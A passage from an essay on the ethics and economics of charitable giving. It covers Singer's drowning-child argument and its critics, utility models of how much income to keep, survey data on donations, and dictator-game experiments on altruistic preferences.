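The 2016 essay describes a simpler practice. Open Philanthropy funded each cause until returns fell steeply or the money would clearly do more good elsewhere, and roughly compared possible grants with giving cash directly to poor people. Karnofsky saw little sign of diminishing returns to cash transfers. If all the causes could be measured on one scale, a funder with enough money would support each of the others until another dollar to it did no more good than a dollar given as cash, then give the rest as cash. Coefficient Giving still publishes the essay, with a warning that some of it may be outdated. Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024.

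He recommended diversification to some donors, but wrote that it made no sense for someone who was highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest, or for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

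## Dividing an income between oneself and strangers

Landsburg's donor has already decided how much to give and only has to pick a charity. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) asked how much of an income a person should keep. He wrote it in November 1971, after poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees.

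Singer starts from the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it should therefore wade in, even though this will muddy their clothes. Singer holds that distance makes no moral difference, and neither does the number of other people who could help. He concludes that people who buy clothes they don't need for warmth ought to give the money to famine relief instead. The pupils in Yudkowsky's story argue about Singer's drowning child.

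Singer's pond example involves only one child, but there were millions of refugees. By his figures, keeping them all alive for a year would cost £464 million, or about £52 each, and all donors together had so far given £65 million. Someone who had just paid for one refugee could pay for another at the same price and with the same result. The donor therefore faces the choice between £52 of clothes and a year of a refugee's life repeatedly, like the choice between an apple and an orange, except that the donor is a little poorer each time.

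Singer accepts this implication. He thinks the correct version of the principle requires people to give until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them living in nearly the same conditions as the refugees. He also offers a moderate version, which asks people to give up only what has no moral significance. He thinks even that would slow down the consumer society and might end it.

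Singer considers the reply that nobody has to give more than £5, because £5 from everyone in similar circumstances would be enough. That would follow if the others gave, but most of them don't, so a donor's sixth pound does as much good as the fifth.

### A pond on the way to the bank

Most people agree that they should save the child, but not that they should give away nearly everything. Travis Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), argues that the two judgements are consistent. When people imagine the pond, they assume that they will face such an emergency at most once. Their answer doesn't commit them to making the same sacrifice for the rest of their lives, as Singer's principle requires.

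Timmerman's own example removes that assumption. Hackers are taking $200 from Lisa's account every five minutes and will continue until she appears in person at her bank, which is across the street. On the way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a small child who will drown unless someone pulls the child out. Each rescue takes about five minutes and so costs her $200. Once she enters the bank, the remaining children drown. The same happens every day for the rest of her life.

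Under Singer's principle, Lisa must keep rescuing children until she has lost her house, her car and her books, and she may never rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks that on at least one day in 80 years she is morally permitted to stop the hackers early, perhaps to go to the theatre. One such day is enough to refute the principle, since an evening at the theatre matters far less than a child's life. He adds that Lisa probably still ought to rescue a great many children, and that people in rich countries should give as much as she would be obliged to sacrifice.

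Someone might object that our intuitions about such a strange case are unreliable. Timmerman replies that our intuition about the single pond is open to the same doubt, so Singer can't rely on one and dismiss the other. His reply works against an argument that begins from what readers already believe, but he acknowledges that it doesn't work against someone who accepts Singer's principle on other grounds.

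His conclusion is also about what Lisa is permitted to do rather than what she would prefer. If she is permitted either to rescue the next child or to go to the theatre, she is not morally required to maximise a particular utility function, although she may still have one of her own.

### One rescue at a time, or all of them together

The philosopher Garrett Cullity asked whether a person in Lisa's position should judge each sacrifice separately or add them up. According to Brand-Ballard's review of Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), the iterative approach treats each further life as though it were the first, while the aggregative approach takes into account what the person has already given. Cullity argues that the iterative approach leads to what he calls the Extreme Demand, which requires a person to keep giving until no lives remain to be saved, or until saving one more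 would by itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse a refusal.

The two approaches diverge quickly. Suppose that under the iterative approach Lisa may refuse a rescue only when $200 is more than 1% of the money she has left for the year, and that under the aggregative approach she may stop once her losses reach a tenth of her income.

| Lisa's income | Rescues, judged one by one | Money left | Rescues, judged in total | Money left |
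|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 150 | $20,000 | 25 | $45,000 |
| $200,000 | 900 | $20,000 | 100 | $180,000 |

If Lisa judges each rescue separately, she ends up with $20,000 whatever she earns, because her past losses affect each decision only through the money she has left. She keeps nine tenths of any income if she instead judges the rescues in total.

Limiting the total looks reasonable from Lisa's point of view but less so from that of a child in the pond. Cullity points out that the next child needs help just as much as the last one did, and that Lisa's earlier rescues do not help that child. He also rejects the idea that each person owes only a fair share of what everyone together should give. If most people refuse, he argues, the rest must divide the work again among themselves, and their fair shares rise until they reach the Extreme Demand.

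Cullity nevertheless rejects the Extreme Demand. He argues that we have reason to save a drowning man partly because of what the man would go on to enjoy, including friendships and personal projects. The Extreme Demand makes it wrong to pursue such things beyond a bare minimum. But if it is wrong for someone to have something, Cullity says, their interest in it can't oblige us to help them get it, just as we shouldn't help a gangster whose gun has jammed. The Extreme Demand would then remove much of the reason for saving the man, and the argument for the Extreme Demand starts from that reason.

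Brand-Ballard is not convinced. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river, and you own some of them but stole the rest. It may be wrong for me to retrieve the bag, but your interest in your own diamonds still counts for something. Similarly, a drowning man's friendships can give us a reason to save him even if he ought to have spent less time on them and more on helping others. This seems right, so refuting the Extreme Demand would require some other argument.

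If Cullity's argument succeeds, it justifies only some kinds of personal spending. The summary of Cullity's chapter *Requirement* (2004) describes the resulting view as "not puritanical" but still demanding, because other kinds remain hard to defend. Someone whose salary rises from $50,000 to $200,000 may not need four times as much money for friendships and projects, so such a view probably wouldn't let them keep nine tenths of their salary.

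### The thirty-seventh child

In *More Drowning Children*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to explain why people judge the repeated case more gently. He imagines a cabin downstream of a vast city, where a drowning child floats past about once an hour. You live there for a few months while builders repair your house, and you save one child a day. Five years later, back home, you see a single child drowning in the local river, and saving this one would cost you ten times as much as any earlier rescue. Alexander thinks most people would excuse you for letting the 37th child float past the cabin, but not for ignoring the one at home.

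He calls this "a sort of declining marginal utility of moral goods". The first rescue makes you feel good about yourself and a hero to other people, but by the 37th those rewards have run out. The 37th child's life is worth as much as the first's, so only the benefit to the rescuer declines. That benefit also seems to recover, as an appetite for apples does overnight, since you are again fully obliged to help the child in your home town.

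A simpler explanation is that endless rescues would ruin your life. Alexander doubts this explanation, because demanding 37 rescues a day still seems harsh even if they took only a few hours and left time for everything else. He also argues that parents can't excuse themselves from looking after their own children by saying that it will ruin their lives. He is guessing what most people would say and cites no survey.

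Alexander thinks treating this pattern as a guide to what is right would be a serious mistake, because it mostly describes how to look good. He asks instead what people would agree to before they knew whether they would be born rich or poor. He thinks they would all pay a modest amount into a common fund and ask whoever was nearest to act in an emergency. The cabin's owner would owe no more than anyone else, and the fund would pay for a lifeguard.

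No such fund exists. Cullity concludes that when other people fail to contribute, they leave more for everyone else to do. Alexander draws the opposite conclusion, that the cabin owner who lets some children pass isn't betraying an agreement that others are keeping. He still considers it virtuous to give as if the agreement were in force.

### How much to keep

A utility function can describe how much someone gives without showing how much they ought to give. Suppose a person who spends *c* dollars a year on themselves gets utility ln(*c*), and the same formula applies to strangers who live on $500 a year. An extra dollar then adds about 1/*c* to the person's utility and about 1/500 to a stranger's. Let *w* be the weight the person puts on a stranger's utility, where 1 means caring about a stranger as much as about oneself.

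Giving is nearly linear because there are so many strangers. If a donor divides $10,000 among a thousand people, each of them goes from $500 to $510, and the gift does 99% as much good as it would if the value of a dollar to them didn't fall at all. With an income of *y*, the person's utility is therefore

U = ln(c) + w(y − c)/500

where a constant for the strangers' existing utility drops out. The person does best to keep money until one more dollar of their own spending is worth the same as a dollar given:

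1/c = w/500, so c = 500/w

The amount a person keeps before giving to strangers doesn't depend on their income. It is $50,000 at a weight of 0.01 and $25,000 at 0.02. They give away everything above that amount, and someone who earns less gives nothing.

| Income | Gift at w = 0.01 | Share of income | Gift at w = 0.02 | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $0 | 0% | $15,000 | 38% |
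| $60,000 | $10,000 | 17% | $35,000 | 58% |
| $200,000 | $150,000 | 75% | $175,000 | 88% |
| $2 million | $1,950,000 | 97.5% | $1,975,000 | 99% |

These are large gifts from people who care about a stranger only a hundredth or a fiftieth as much as about themselves. They are large because a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to the stranger as to someone with $50,000. At a weight of 1, the person keeps $500, as Singer's stronger principle recommends.

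The result doesn't depend on the logarithm. As long as each extra dollar spent on oneself is worth less than the last, the person spends the same amount on themselves at any income high enough to reach that amount. For example, the consumer from the first section whose utility was 2*y* + √*x* would buy the same quarter of a unit of *x* with an income of $200 as with $2, once the price of *y* had fallen to $2.

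In this model, a person always keeps some income, however much weight they give to strangers, as the Watcher says they must. But once they have kept $50,000, they give all of any pay rise to strangers.

### What people give

Few people give in this way. Jonathan Meer and Benjamin Priday followed 10,665 American households from 2000 to 2016 and found that average giving, adjusted for outliers, ranged from 1.44% to 2.01% of income across income groups, according to EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020). The adjustment makes the most difference for the lowest income group, households with incomes up to $11,200. Without it, they appear to give more than a third of their income, because the group includes rich retirees who give out of their savings.

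The model can match these figures only if the weight on strangers falls as income rises. Someone who earns $60,000 and gives 1.5% of it spends $59,100, which implies a weight of about 0.0085. Someone who earns $200,000 and gives the same share spends $197,000, which implies about 0.0025.

Meer and Priday also looked at what happens when the same household gets richer, which matters because people who earn more might care less about strangers. They estimate that when a household's income rises from $60,000 to $70,000, its giving rises by about 26%. A household that gave $900 before would give another $234 and keep the other $9,766. In the model, a household that already gives something would give away the whole $10,000.

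More recent figures on average giving are no higher. CAF America's *7 key takeaways about generosity in the U.S.*, based on a survey for the 2026 World Giving Report, puts the average American's giving in 2025 at 0.9% of income, or 1.5% among those who gave. AP-NORC's *Most adults have donated to charities this year* describes a poll in which 32% of adults with household incomes of at least $100,000 had given $500 or more so far that year, compared with 22% of those with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000 and 11% of those with lower incomes. With a weight of 0.01, every household with an income of $100,000 would give at least $50,000.

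Averages alone can't rule the model out. If one in 50 people with an income of $200,000 gave away three quarters of it and the others gave nothing, the group's average would be 1.5%. The amount each person gives is better evidence. In the AP-NORC poll, about a fifth of adults had given between $1 and $50, and a third had given between $51 and $500. Someone with a weight of 0.01 would give between $1 and $500 in a year only if their income was between $50,000 and $50,500.

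Households at the very top do give larger shares. Using tax records, EconoFact roughly estimates the share at 3.44% for incomes between $2 million and $5 million, and about 8.6% for incomes of $10 million or more. InvestmentNews' *Affluent Americans are leading the way in philanthropy, finds BofA study* (2025) reports that the average gift among affluent American households was over $33,000 in 2024. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fewer rich donors gave last year while young donors gained ground* puts the median income in the same study at $350,000. At that income, the model with a weight of 0.01 predicts a gift of $300,000. A few very large gifts can pull up an average, so the typical household in the study may have given well under $33,000.

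On average, people in poorer countries give a larger share of their income, which is the opposite of the model's pattern. The Charities Aid Foundation (2025) found that people in low-income countries gave an average of 1.45% of their income, compared with 0.7% in high-income countries. Its next survey, described in *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026), found 1.6% in Africa and 0.6% in Europe. Both surveys count gifts to charities, gifts made directly to people in need, and gifts made for religious reasons.

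### Why a pay rise isn't given away

Some of the obvious explanations account for why gifts are small but not for why they stay a steady share of income. One is that Americans are wary of charities that work abroad. CAF America found that only 28% have high trust in them, compared with 60% for local ones. Suppose a donor with a weight of 0.01 believes that only a tenth of each dollar reaches anyone in need. In the model, the donor then keeps the first $500,000 of income instead of the first $50,000, so most people with that belief would give nothing. This doesn't explain why someone gives $900 at one income and a little over $1,100 at a slightly higher one, because anyone who gives at all in the model still gives away every further dollar.

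Commitments that grow with income are a better explanation. Suppose the first *h* dollars go on a mortgage, school fees and other bills that the person feels unable to cut, and only spending beyond that brings utility. If this utility is ln(*c* − *h*), the person keeps *h* + 500/*w*. At a weight of 0.01, someone on $60,000 with bills of $9,100 would give $900, and someone on $200,000 with bills of $147,000 would give $3,000. Two thirds of Americans who gave nothing in 2025 said in the survey that they couldn't afford to, and CAF America notes that even affluent households tend to feel this way. But for commitments to explain Meer and Priday's result, they would have to rise by almost as much as income does.

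The value of giving may also diminish for the giver. Suppose the person's utility is

U = ln(c) + 0.022 ln(400 + g)

where *g* is the amount given in a year. The person gives $900 at an income of $60,000, about $1,115 at $70,000 and about $3,900 at $200,000. Those gifts are between 1.5% and 2% of income, and the rise from $60,000 to $70,000 increases giving by 24%, close to Meer and Priday's 26%. I chose the two constants to fit, so the match is not evidence that people have this utility function, and below about $18,000 the function wrongly predicts no giving at all. It does show that an additive utility function with a selfish term and an unselfish term can produce roughly the giving that Meer and Priday observed.

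A utility function in which each extra dollar given counts for less is hard to explain as concern for the strangers themselves, because a donor's thousandth dollar helps them as much as the first. Warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself, explains it much better, as does Alexander's account of the 37th child.

Custom could produce the same pattern even if people aren't maximising a utility function. If people think of a decent gift as a percentage of income, as in a tithe, their giving will rise with their pay. CAF America found that people who feel more connected to their communities give 1.4% of their income, while those who feel less connected give 0.5%. This is consistent with a social norm, though generous people may also be more likely to join groups.

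Much of this giving doesn't go to strangers on $500 a year. An average of 14% of donations worldwide go to international charities, according to Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings*. Donation figures also leave out other unselfish effort, such as campaigning. Neri, in a 2026 review of David Edmonds's *Death in a Shallow Pond*, asks which charity the abolitionists should have given to. Singer sympathised with people who thought campaigning more important than giving.

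The figures are therefore strong evidence against one utility function, in which strangers have a fixed weight and utility is linear in the amount given. They don't show that people's utility functions lack an unselfish term, and we can't tell from them whether the term that fits best represents a value, a pleasure or a custom.

### Values with a ceiling

With logarithmic utility, spending another dollar always adds some value. Other values, such as having enough to eat, have a ceiling. Suppose each dollar a person spends on their own comfort is worth 3 units up to $40,000 and nothing after that, while each dollar given to strangers is worth 1 unit at any amount. On an income of $60,000, the person keeps $40,000 and gives $20,000. On $1 million, they still keep $40,000 and give $960,000. Comfort gets only 4% of the larger income, but spending more on it would not make the person any more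 comfortable.

Once a person has fully met the value that has a ceiling, all their remaining money goes to the value without one, because it is the only one that more money can serve. This is the same collapse onto one good as in the apples and oranges example, but it applies only to the remaining money. Spending only 4% of a budget on comfort therefore doesn't show that a person cares little about comfort, since 4% may be enough to meet that value in full.

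Having a ceiling doesn't guarantee that a value gets anything. If a dollar given were worth 4 units instead of 1, the person would spend nothing on comfort at any income. With a value that flattens gradually, the outcome lies between these extremes. Let comfort be worth

V(1 − e<sup>−c/10,000</sup>)

where V is the ceiling, and each further $10,000 closes about 63% of the remaining gap to it. If the first dollar of comfort is worth 50 times as much as a dollar given, the person keeps about $39,100 and reaches 98% of the ceiling. If it is worth only twice as much, they keep about $6,900 and reach 50%.

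A higher income doesn't change these amounts once the person earns enough to reach them, but a more effective charity does. Suppose a new charity does ten times as much good per dollar. For the person whose first dollar of comfort was worth 50 times as much as a gift, that dollar is now worth only five times as much. They cut their own spending to about $16,100, which gets them to 80% of the ceiling. If the charity does 50 times as much good, they spend nothing on comfort.

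One good can take most of a growing budget even when neither good's value is linear or has a ceiling. Suppose utility is ln(*c*) + 0.01√*g*, where *c* is spending on oneself and *g* is giving. Both values flatten, but the value of giving flattens more slowly. Someone with $30,000 keeps $20,000 of it. With $1.2 million they keep $200,000, and with $102 million they keep $2 million. Their own spending grows a hundredfold while its share of the budget falls from two thirds to about 2%. In the tax figures for the highest American incomes, the share kept also falls as income rises, but far more slowly.

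The needs of strangers may also be limited. Singer notes that if everyone gave as much as possible to the Bengal refugees at once, there would be more money than the refugees could use. A donor rich enough to meet all those needs would have to spend any remaining money on something else they value.

A person may also gamble with a value that they would meet in full if outcomes were certain. Suppose the person whose own comfort is worth 3 units per dollar up to $40,000 can choose between $50,000 for sure and a coin flip for $400,000 or nothing. The sure sum pays for full comfort and a gift of $10,000, worth 130,000 units in all. Winning the flip pays for full comfort and a gift of $360,000, worth 480,000 units, so the flip is worth 240,000 on average. An expected utility maximiser with these values takes the flip, which leaves a 50% chance of having no money for comfort.

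## Laboratory choices between money for oneself and money for another

Polls and tax records show how much people give, but not how much they would give if each dollar did three times as much good. Economists can test this in a laboratory by having one person divide money with a stranger, then changing how much the stranger receives for each dollar the person gives up. Someone with a linear utility function, which puts one fixed weight on their own money and another on the stranger's, will keep everything at some rates and give everything away at others.

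Most of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to split a sum of money with an anonymous second person, who has no say. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) traces the game to a 1986 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students made a hypothetical choice between splitting $20 evenly and keeping $18 of it, and three quarters chose the even split. In later versions with real money, usually more than 60% of dictators give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the total.

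Any single split of the money fits some utility function, so testing whether someone has a consistent one requires several choices at different prices.

### Forty tokens at two prices

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had one person, the dictator, divide tokens with another. In one decision, each of 40 tokens was worth 3 points if the dictator kept it and 1 point if the other person received it. In another, these values were reversed. To give the other person one point, the dictator therefore gave up 3 points in the first case and a third of a point in the second.

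Suppose a dictator gives generously when giving is expensive and very little when it is cheap:

| Value of a token | Tokens passed | Dictator's points | Other person's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to the dictator, 1 to the other | 34 | 18 | 34 |
| 1 to the dictator, 3 to the other | 4 | 36 | 12 |

When giving was expensive, the dictator chose 18 points for themselves and 34 for the other person. They could have passed 28 tokens instead, for 36 and 28, which is better than 36 and 12. So they must prefer 18 and 34 to 36 and 12. When giving was cheap, they chose 36 and 12. They could have passed 22 tokens instead, for 18 and 66, which is better than 18 and 34. So they must also prefer 36 and 12 to 18 and 34. These preferences contradict each other, so no utility function that rises with both people's money can produce both choices.

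The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those across a longer chain of choices. If a person chooses A when they could have afforded B, A must be at least as good for them as B. If a chain of such choices leads from A to Z, the person must never choose Z when they could have bought A and had something left over. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's choices from budgets like these pass the test exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits them all. The function needn't be linear or give any weight to the other person's money, so someone who keeps every token always passes.

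Economists grade a failure by how much they must shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The dictator in the example scores 0.73, because the contradiction disappears once both budgets are cut to about 73% of their original size.

### Students who gave everything or nothing

Andreoni and Miller recruited 176 volunteers from economics courses. Each volunteer made eight decisions, or eleven in the last of the five sessions, about how to divide 40 to 100 tokens between themselves and another person. Giving the other person a point cost the volunteer between a third of a point and 3 points, or between a quarter of a point and 4 points in the last session. Each point was worth ten cents, and the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision for each volunteer.

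Eighteen students broke the rule, but for 14 of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction. Only three scored below 0.95, so utility functions fit the choices of over 98% of the students exactly or almost exactly. The test was hard to pass by chance. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random, 78% failed on eight budgets and 95% on eleven.

The students' utility functions differed greatly. Forty students, or 23%, kept everything, while 25, or 14%, always gave the other person exactly as much as they kept. Another 11, or 6%, treated the two payoffs as perfect substitutes. Their utility is their own points plus the other person's, so they picked only one good, passing all their tokens when the other person gained more from each one and keeping them all when they themselves gained more.

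When a token was worth the same to both people, this function values every split equally, and the 11 students chose differently. Six kept everything, three split the money evenly, one gave it all away, and one split $6 evenly but kept all of $10. The six who kept everything might have valued a stranger's dollar at anything from 50 cents to a dollar. The 40 who never gave may also have valued it a little. In the first four sessions, giving up a dollar never provided the stranger with more than three, so a linear agent who valued a stranger's dollar at 30 cents would have kept every token. Together, the 40 and the 11 make up 29% of the sample.

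Andreoni and Miller sorted the other 100 students by the closest of the three patterns and estimated a CES function for each group. The CES family runs from fixed proportions to the linear case. The table gives the share of tokens a student would keep under each exact rule or estimated function.

| Group | Students | Elasticity of substitution | Kept when a token is worth 1 to self, 3 to other | Kept when worth the same | Kept when worth 3 to self, 1 to other |
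|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal payoffs | 25 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Perfect substitutes | 11 | Infinite | 0% | Any share | 100% |
| Nearest to selfish | 43 | 2.6 | 77% | 95% | 99% |
| Nearest to equal payoffs | 28 or 29 | 0.74 | 68% | 62% | 55% |
| Nearest to perfect substitutes | 28 or 29 | 3.0 | 22% | 72% | 96% |

The group nearest to perfect substitutes gave much more when giving was cheap, but still kept about a fifth of the tokens when each would have been worth three times as much to the other person. In a review of the experiment, Eckel (2021) compares the students' giving to shopping because it responded to prices and budgets much as consumers' purchases do.

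Some students gave up money to make another person poorer. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each person got and let the student choose one value for all the tokens, from 0 to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens whose partner had 130 could choose 10 cents, which gave the student $1 and the partner $13, or 6 cents, which gave them $0.60 and $7.80. Eight of the 34 students chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when the other person had more. A utility function could explain the choices of four of the eight, but it would have to fall, over some range, as the other person's money rose.

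### Fifty choices each

Eight choices are too few to estimate one person's utility function precisely. In *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2005), Fisman, Kariv and Markovits had 76 Berkeley undergraduates make 50 choices each by clicking on a graph that showed every affordable split. The computer drew each budget at random, so the price of giving varied widely.

With so many chances to violate GARP, only eight students never did, and all eight always kept all the money. But 54 of the 76 scored above 0.90, and 41 scored above 0.95. Among 25,000 simulated random choosers, the average score was 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90. With only eight budgets, random choices score 0.91 on average, so the high scores in Andreoni and Miller's eight-budget experiment are weaker evidence than they appear. The larger experiment is better evidence that most students' choices come close to fitting a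 single utility function.

Twenty of the 76 students were perfectly selfish, and only two gave every token to whoever gained more. Fisman and colleagues estimated separate CES functions for 45 students, leaving out those who kept nearly everything and those who scored below 0.80. The estimated elasticities ranged from 0.06 to 118, but 43 of the 45 were below 6, and the median was about 1.2. Even with an elasticity of 118, an agent with Yudkowsky's 1% preference for apples would take plenty of oranges. However, a few careless clicks could produce an estimate as low as 118 for a student whose utility was linear.

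For 25 of the 45 students, the elasticity was above 1, so they spent a larger share of their tokens on giving when it was cheap. Fisman and colleagues interpret this as concern for the two people's total payoff. The other 20 spent a larger share when giving was expensive, which tends to narrow the gap between the two payoffs. The published version, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), adds an experiment with three people, because people may trade their own money against a stranger's differently from how they trade one stranger's money against another's.

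### An option to take a dollar

If a dictator's utility depends only on how much money each player ends up with, adding an option can change the dictator's choice only if the dictator chooses the new option. List tested this with students at the University of Maryland. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 and could give any part of it to the other player. In other versions, the dictator could also take money from the other player. In the last version, all the students earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

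| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

When dictators could also take a dollar, the share who gave fell by half. The utility functions that Andreoni and Miller estimated can't explain this. Someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing still has that preference when taking becomes possible, so they should stop giving only if they would rather take the dollar. They would then prefer both giving a dollar and taking one to doing neither, which is impossible under a utility function in which each person's money has constant or diminishing marginal value.

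List suggests that people infer from the options they are given what the experimenter expects. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when the dictator can only give, but it looks decent when the dictator could also have taken $5 from the other person. When the students had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took. The dictators were not indifferent to the other person, since even when they could take unearned money, not all of them took the maximum.

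The samples are small. Each student took part in only one version, so List's experiment can't show that an individual's choices contradict each other, whereas a GARP test can. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 71% and 35%, and the result agrees with a similar experiment by Nicholas Bardsley. Andreoni and Miller's model already let preferences over payoffs shift with features of the game, such as its rules or how anonymous the players are. They left it to later work to find out whether these shifts follow a pattern.

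### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), Dana, Weber and Kuang let people avoid learning how their choice would affect someone else. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes a version in which option A pays the dictator $6 and option B pays $5. The other person gets $1 from one option and $5 from the other, but the dictator doesn't know which is which. The dictator can click a button to find out for free.

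Suppose a dictator would pay $1 so that the other person got $5 instead of $1. This dictator wants B if B is the generous option, and A if A is, since A is then better for both people. They should therefore click to find out which option is generous, whatever the odds, because otherwise they might take $6 and leave the other person with $1. A perfectly selfish dictator has no reason to click or to avoid clicking, since the answer won't change their choice.

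In the original experiment, 44% of dictators chose without looking. That is more than one would expect from how many people chose generously when the experimenters showed them all the payoffs. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the test under double-blind conditions and again found that people stayed ignorant and behaved less fairly. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies with 3,332 participants, of whom 45% chose not to know, with rates from 16% to 73% in individual studies.

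Some of these people may not have bothered to click. More people look when the screen shows the information by default, and in one experiment far more looked when the choice of whether to look had its own screen. But inattention can't be the whole explanation. Grossman and Hua report that people readily override the default when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse, and that in some studies people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money. A wish to avoid feeling selfish can explain why someone would pay to remain ignorant of the other person's payoff, but concern for that payoff can't.

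### A flyer on the door

People also avoid requests outside the laboratory. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent fund-raisers door to door and left a flyer at some houses beforehand with the exact time of the visit. The flyer let people who enjoy giving make sure to be at home, and let people who dislike refusing stay out or ignore the bell. In a working-paper version, List and DellaVigna (2012) report that the flyer cut the share of households that opened the door by 10% to 25%. When the flyer also had a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 30%, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10.

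A person who can refuse at no cost is never worse off for being asked. DellaVigna and colleagues therefore estimated a cost of saying no: $3.80 for a charity in the household's own state and $1.40 for one elsewhere. Suppose someone values a $5 gift to the in-state charity at $2. Giving leaves them $3 worse off and refusing $3.80, so they give if they answer the door, but they would rather not answer. The same person would give $20 only if they valued that gift at $16.20 or more, which fits the finding that mainly small gifts disappeared.

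DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the campaigns made the people they approached worse off on average. In a 2012 piece about the study for Oxford University Press, they recommend letting households opt out, and they expect the same pattern in other high-pressure appeals, such as telephone campaigns and charity auctions. The estimates depend on their model, but the closed doors are direct evidence that people can give even when they would rather not have been asked.

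### Apples, oranges and motives

The economist Bart Wilson doubts that experiments like these measure preferences for other people's welfare. In an essay for Econlib, he imagines a shopper with $4 who could buy an apple for $2 and oranges for $1 each. If she buys four oranges, economists conclude that she prefers them to two oranges and an apple, and don't ask why. If she bought the apple instead, they would add nothing by saying that she suffers "a noncitrus-y disutility from being without an apple".

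Wilson thinks economists make this mistake when they explain why people give up money in an experiment. They add a term for fairness or altruism to the utility function and treat it as the reason for the choice. He cites an experiment in which 67% of people chose $25 for themselves and $15 for another person over $40 for themselves and nothing for the other. In another experiment, after a very different lead-up to the decision, 97% kept the whole $40. When a reader asked whether his complaint was that researchers hadn't established these feelings independently of the choices, he replied that researchers couldn't do so.

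The objection is a good reason not to infer a motive from a gift. A student who splits the tokens equally may care about the other person, follow a rule about fair shares, or wish to look decent to the experimenter, and testing the choices against GARP can't distinguish these motives. But Wilson accepts the utility model for fruit partly because economists can observe prices and budgets and see how the shopper responds when they change. Andreoni and Miller varied both prices and budgets. Their estimates also predicted some behaviour in other experiments. In a repeated game where each player could cooperate or exploit a partner, the estimates implied a cooperation rate between 6% and 22%, and the actual rate was 20%. In games where groups pay into a common fund, they did well for the early rounds but predicted too much giving in the last.

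Wilson goes further in *Social Preferences Aren't Preferences* (2010) and denies that such choices come from separable, private preferences within a person. This is close to the Watcher's claim that selfishness and unselfishness are not components of a utility function. Wilson could be right even if a person's choices pass GARP, because the test shows only that some utility function fits the choices, not that the function's terms correspond to anything in the person's mind.

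### Ten dollars and an hour

The Watcher's inference from mixed behaviour fails for most of these students. They acted both selfishly and unselfishly within a single session, yet a utility function fits their choices closely. The estimated CES functions can also be rewritten as a selfish term plus an unselfish term without changing how they rank outcomes. The exact equal-payoffs rule is the only one that can't be rewritten this way, and it has the same form as the fruit-salad agent's utility function.

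The good fit doesn't prove that people's values are sums, though, because Andreoni and Miller tried only three kinds of function, and all three can be rewritten as sums.

The stakes were also very small. Students earned an average of $9.60 in Andreoni and Miller's first four sessions, which took less than an hour, and $19.74 in the longer last session. Suppose a student cares only about what each person can buy over the year, and the value of money is logarithmic. If both people have $50,000 to spend, another $10 lowers the value of a further dollar by only 0.02%. The curve is practically straight over so small a range, as it is for a donor with $100, so this student should give everything or nothing at almost any price of giving.

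Most students who gave did neither, so the diminishing value of money can't explain their choices. They seem to have tried to get this one split right in isolation, much as people choose snacks differently when they consider them one at a time rather than together. Their choices over $10 are therefore a poor guide to how they would divide $10,000, or a salary.

The experiments also don't show that anyone's utility function is stable over time. The GARP test covered only whether each student's choices were consistent over an hour or so, in one room and under one set of rules. List's results suggest that many of the students would have given the other person a different weight if they had been offered different options. The unselfish term in an estimated function may describe how a person responds to one situation, rather than a fixed value they apply to every choice.

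Even perfectly consistent choices would not rule out the Watcher's looser picture of a person. Five of the students in Fisman and colleagues' experiment kept about half their tokens whatever the price of giving. A utility function that multiplies the two payoffs together fits their choices well, but so does a model of a person with a selfish side and an unselfish side, each of which controls half the tokens and spends them all on what it cares about.

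## Selfish and unselfish parts that bargain with each other

When two people share a budget and want different things, they usually reach a deal that gives each of them something. If a person's selfish and unselfish sides do the same, each side will always get something. This is one way to make sense of the Watcher's claim, in *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*, that you can't satisfy the selfish side with unselfish choices "whatever the ratio".

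Let *x* be the share of a person's time and money that goes to the selfish side. Suppose the selfish side values its share at *x* and the unselfish side values the rest at r(1 − x), where *r* is the ratio that the Watcher mentions. If the person adds the two values, the total is

x + r(1 − x) = r + (1 − r)x

When *r* is below 1, this is highest if everything goes to the selfish side, and when *r* is above 1, it is highest if nothing does. The Watcher claims that for most people *x* stays above zero however large *r* becomes.

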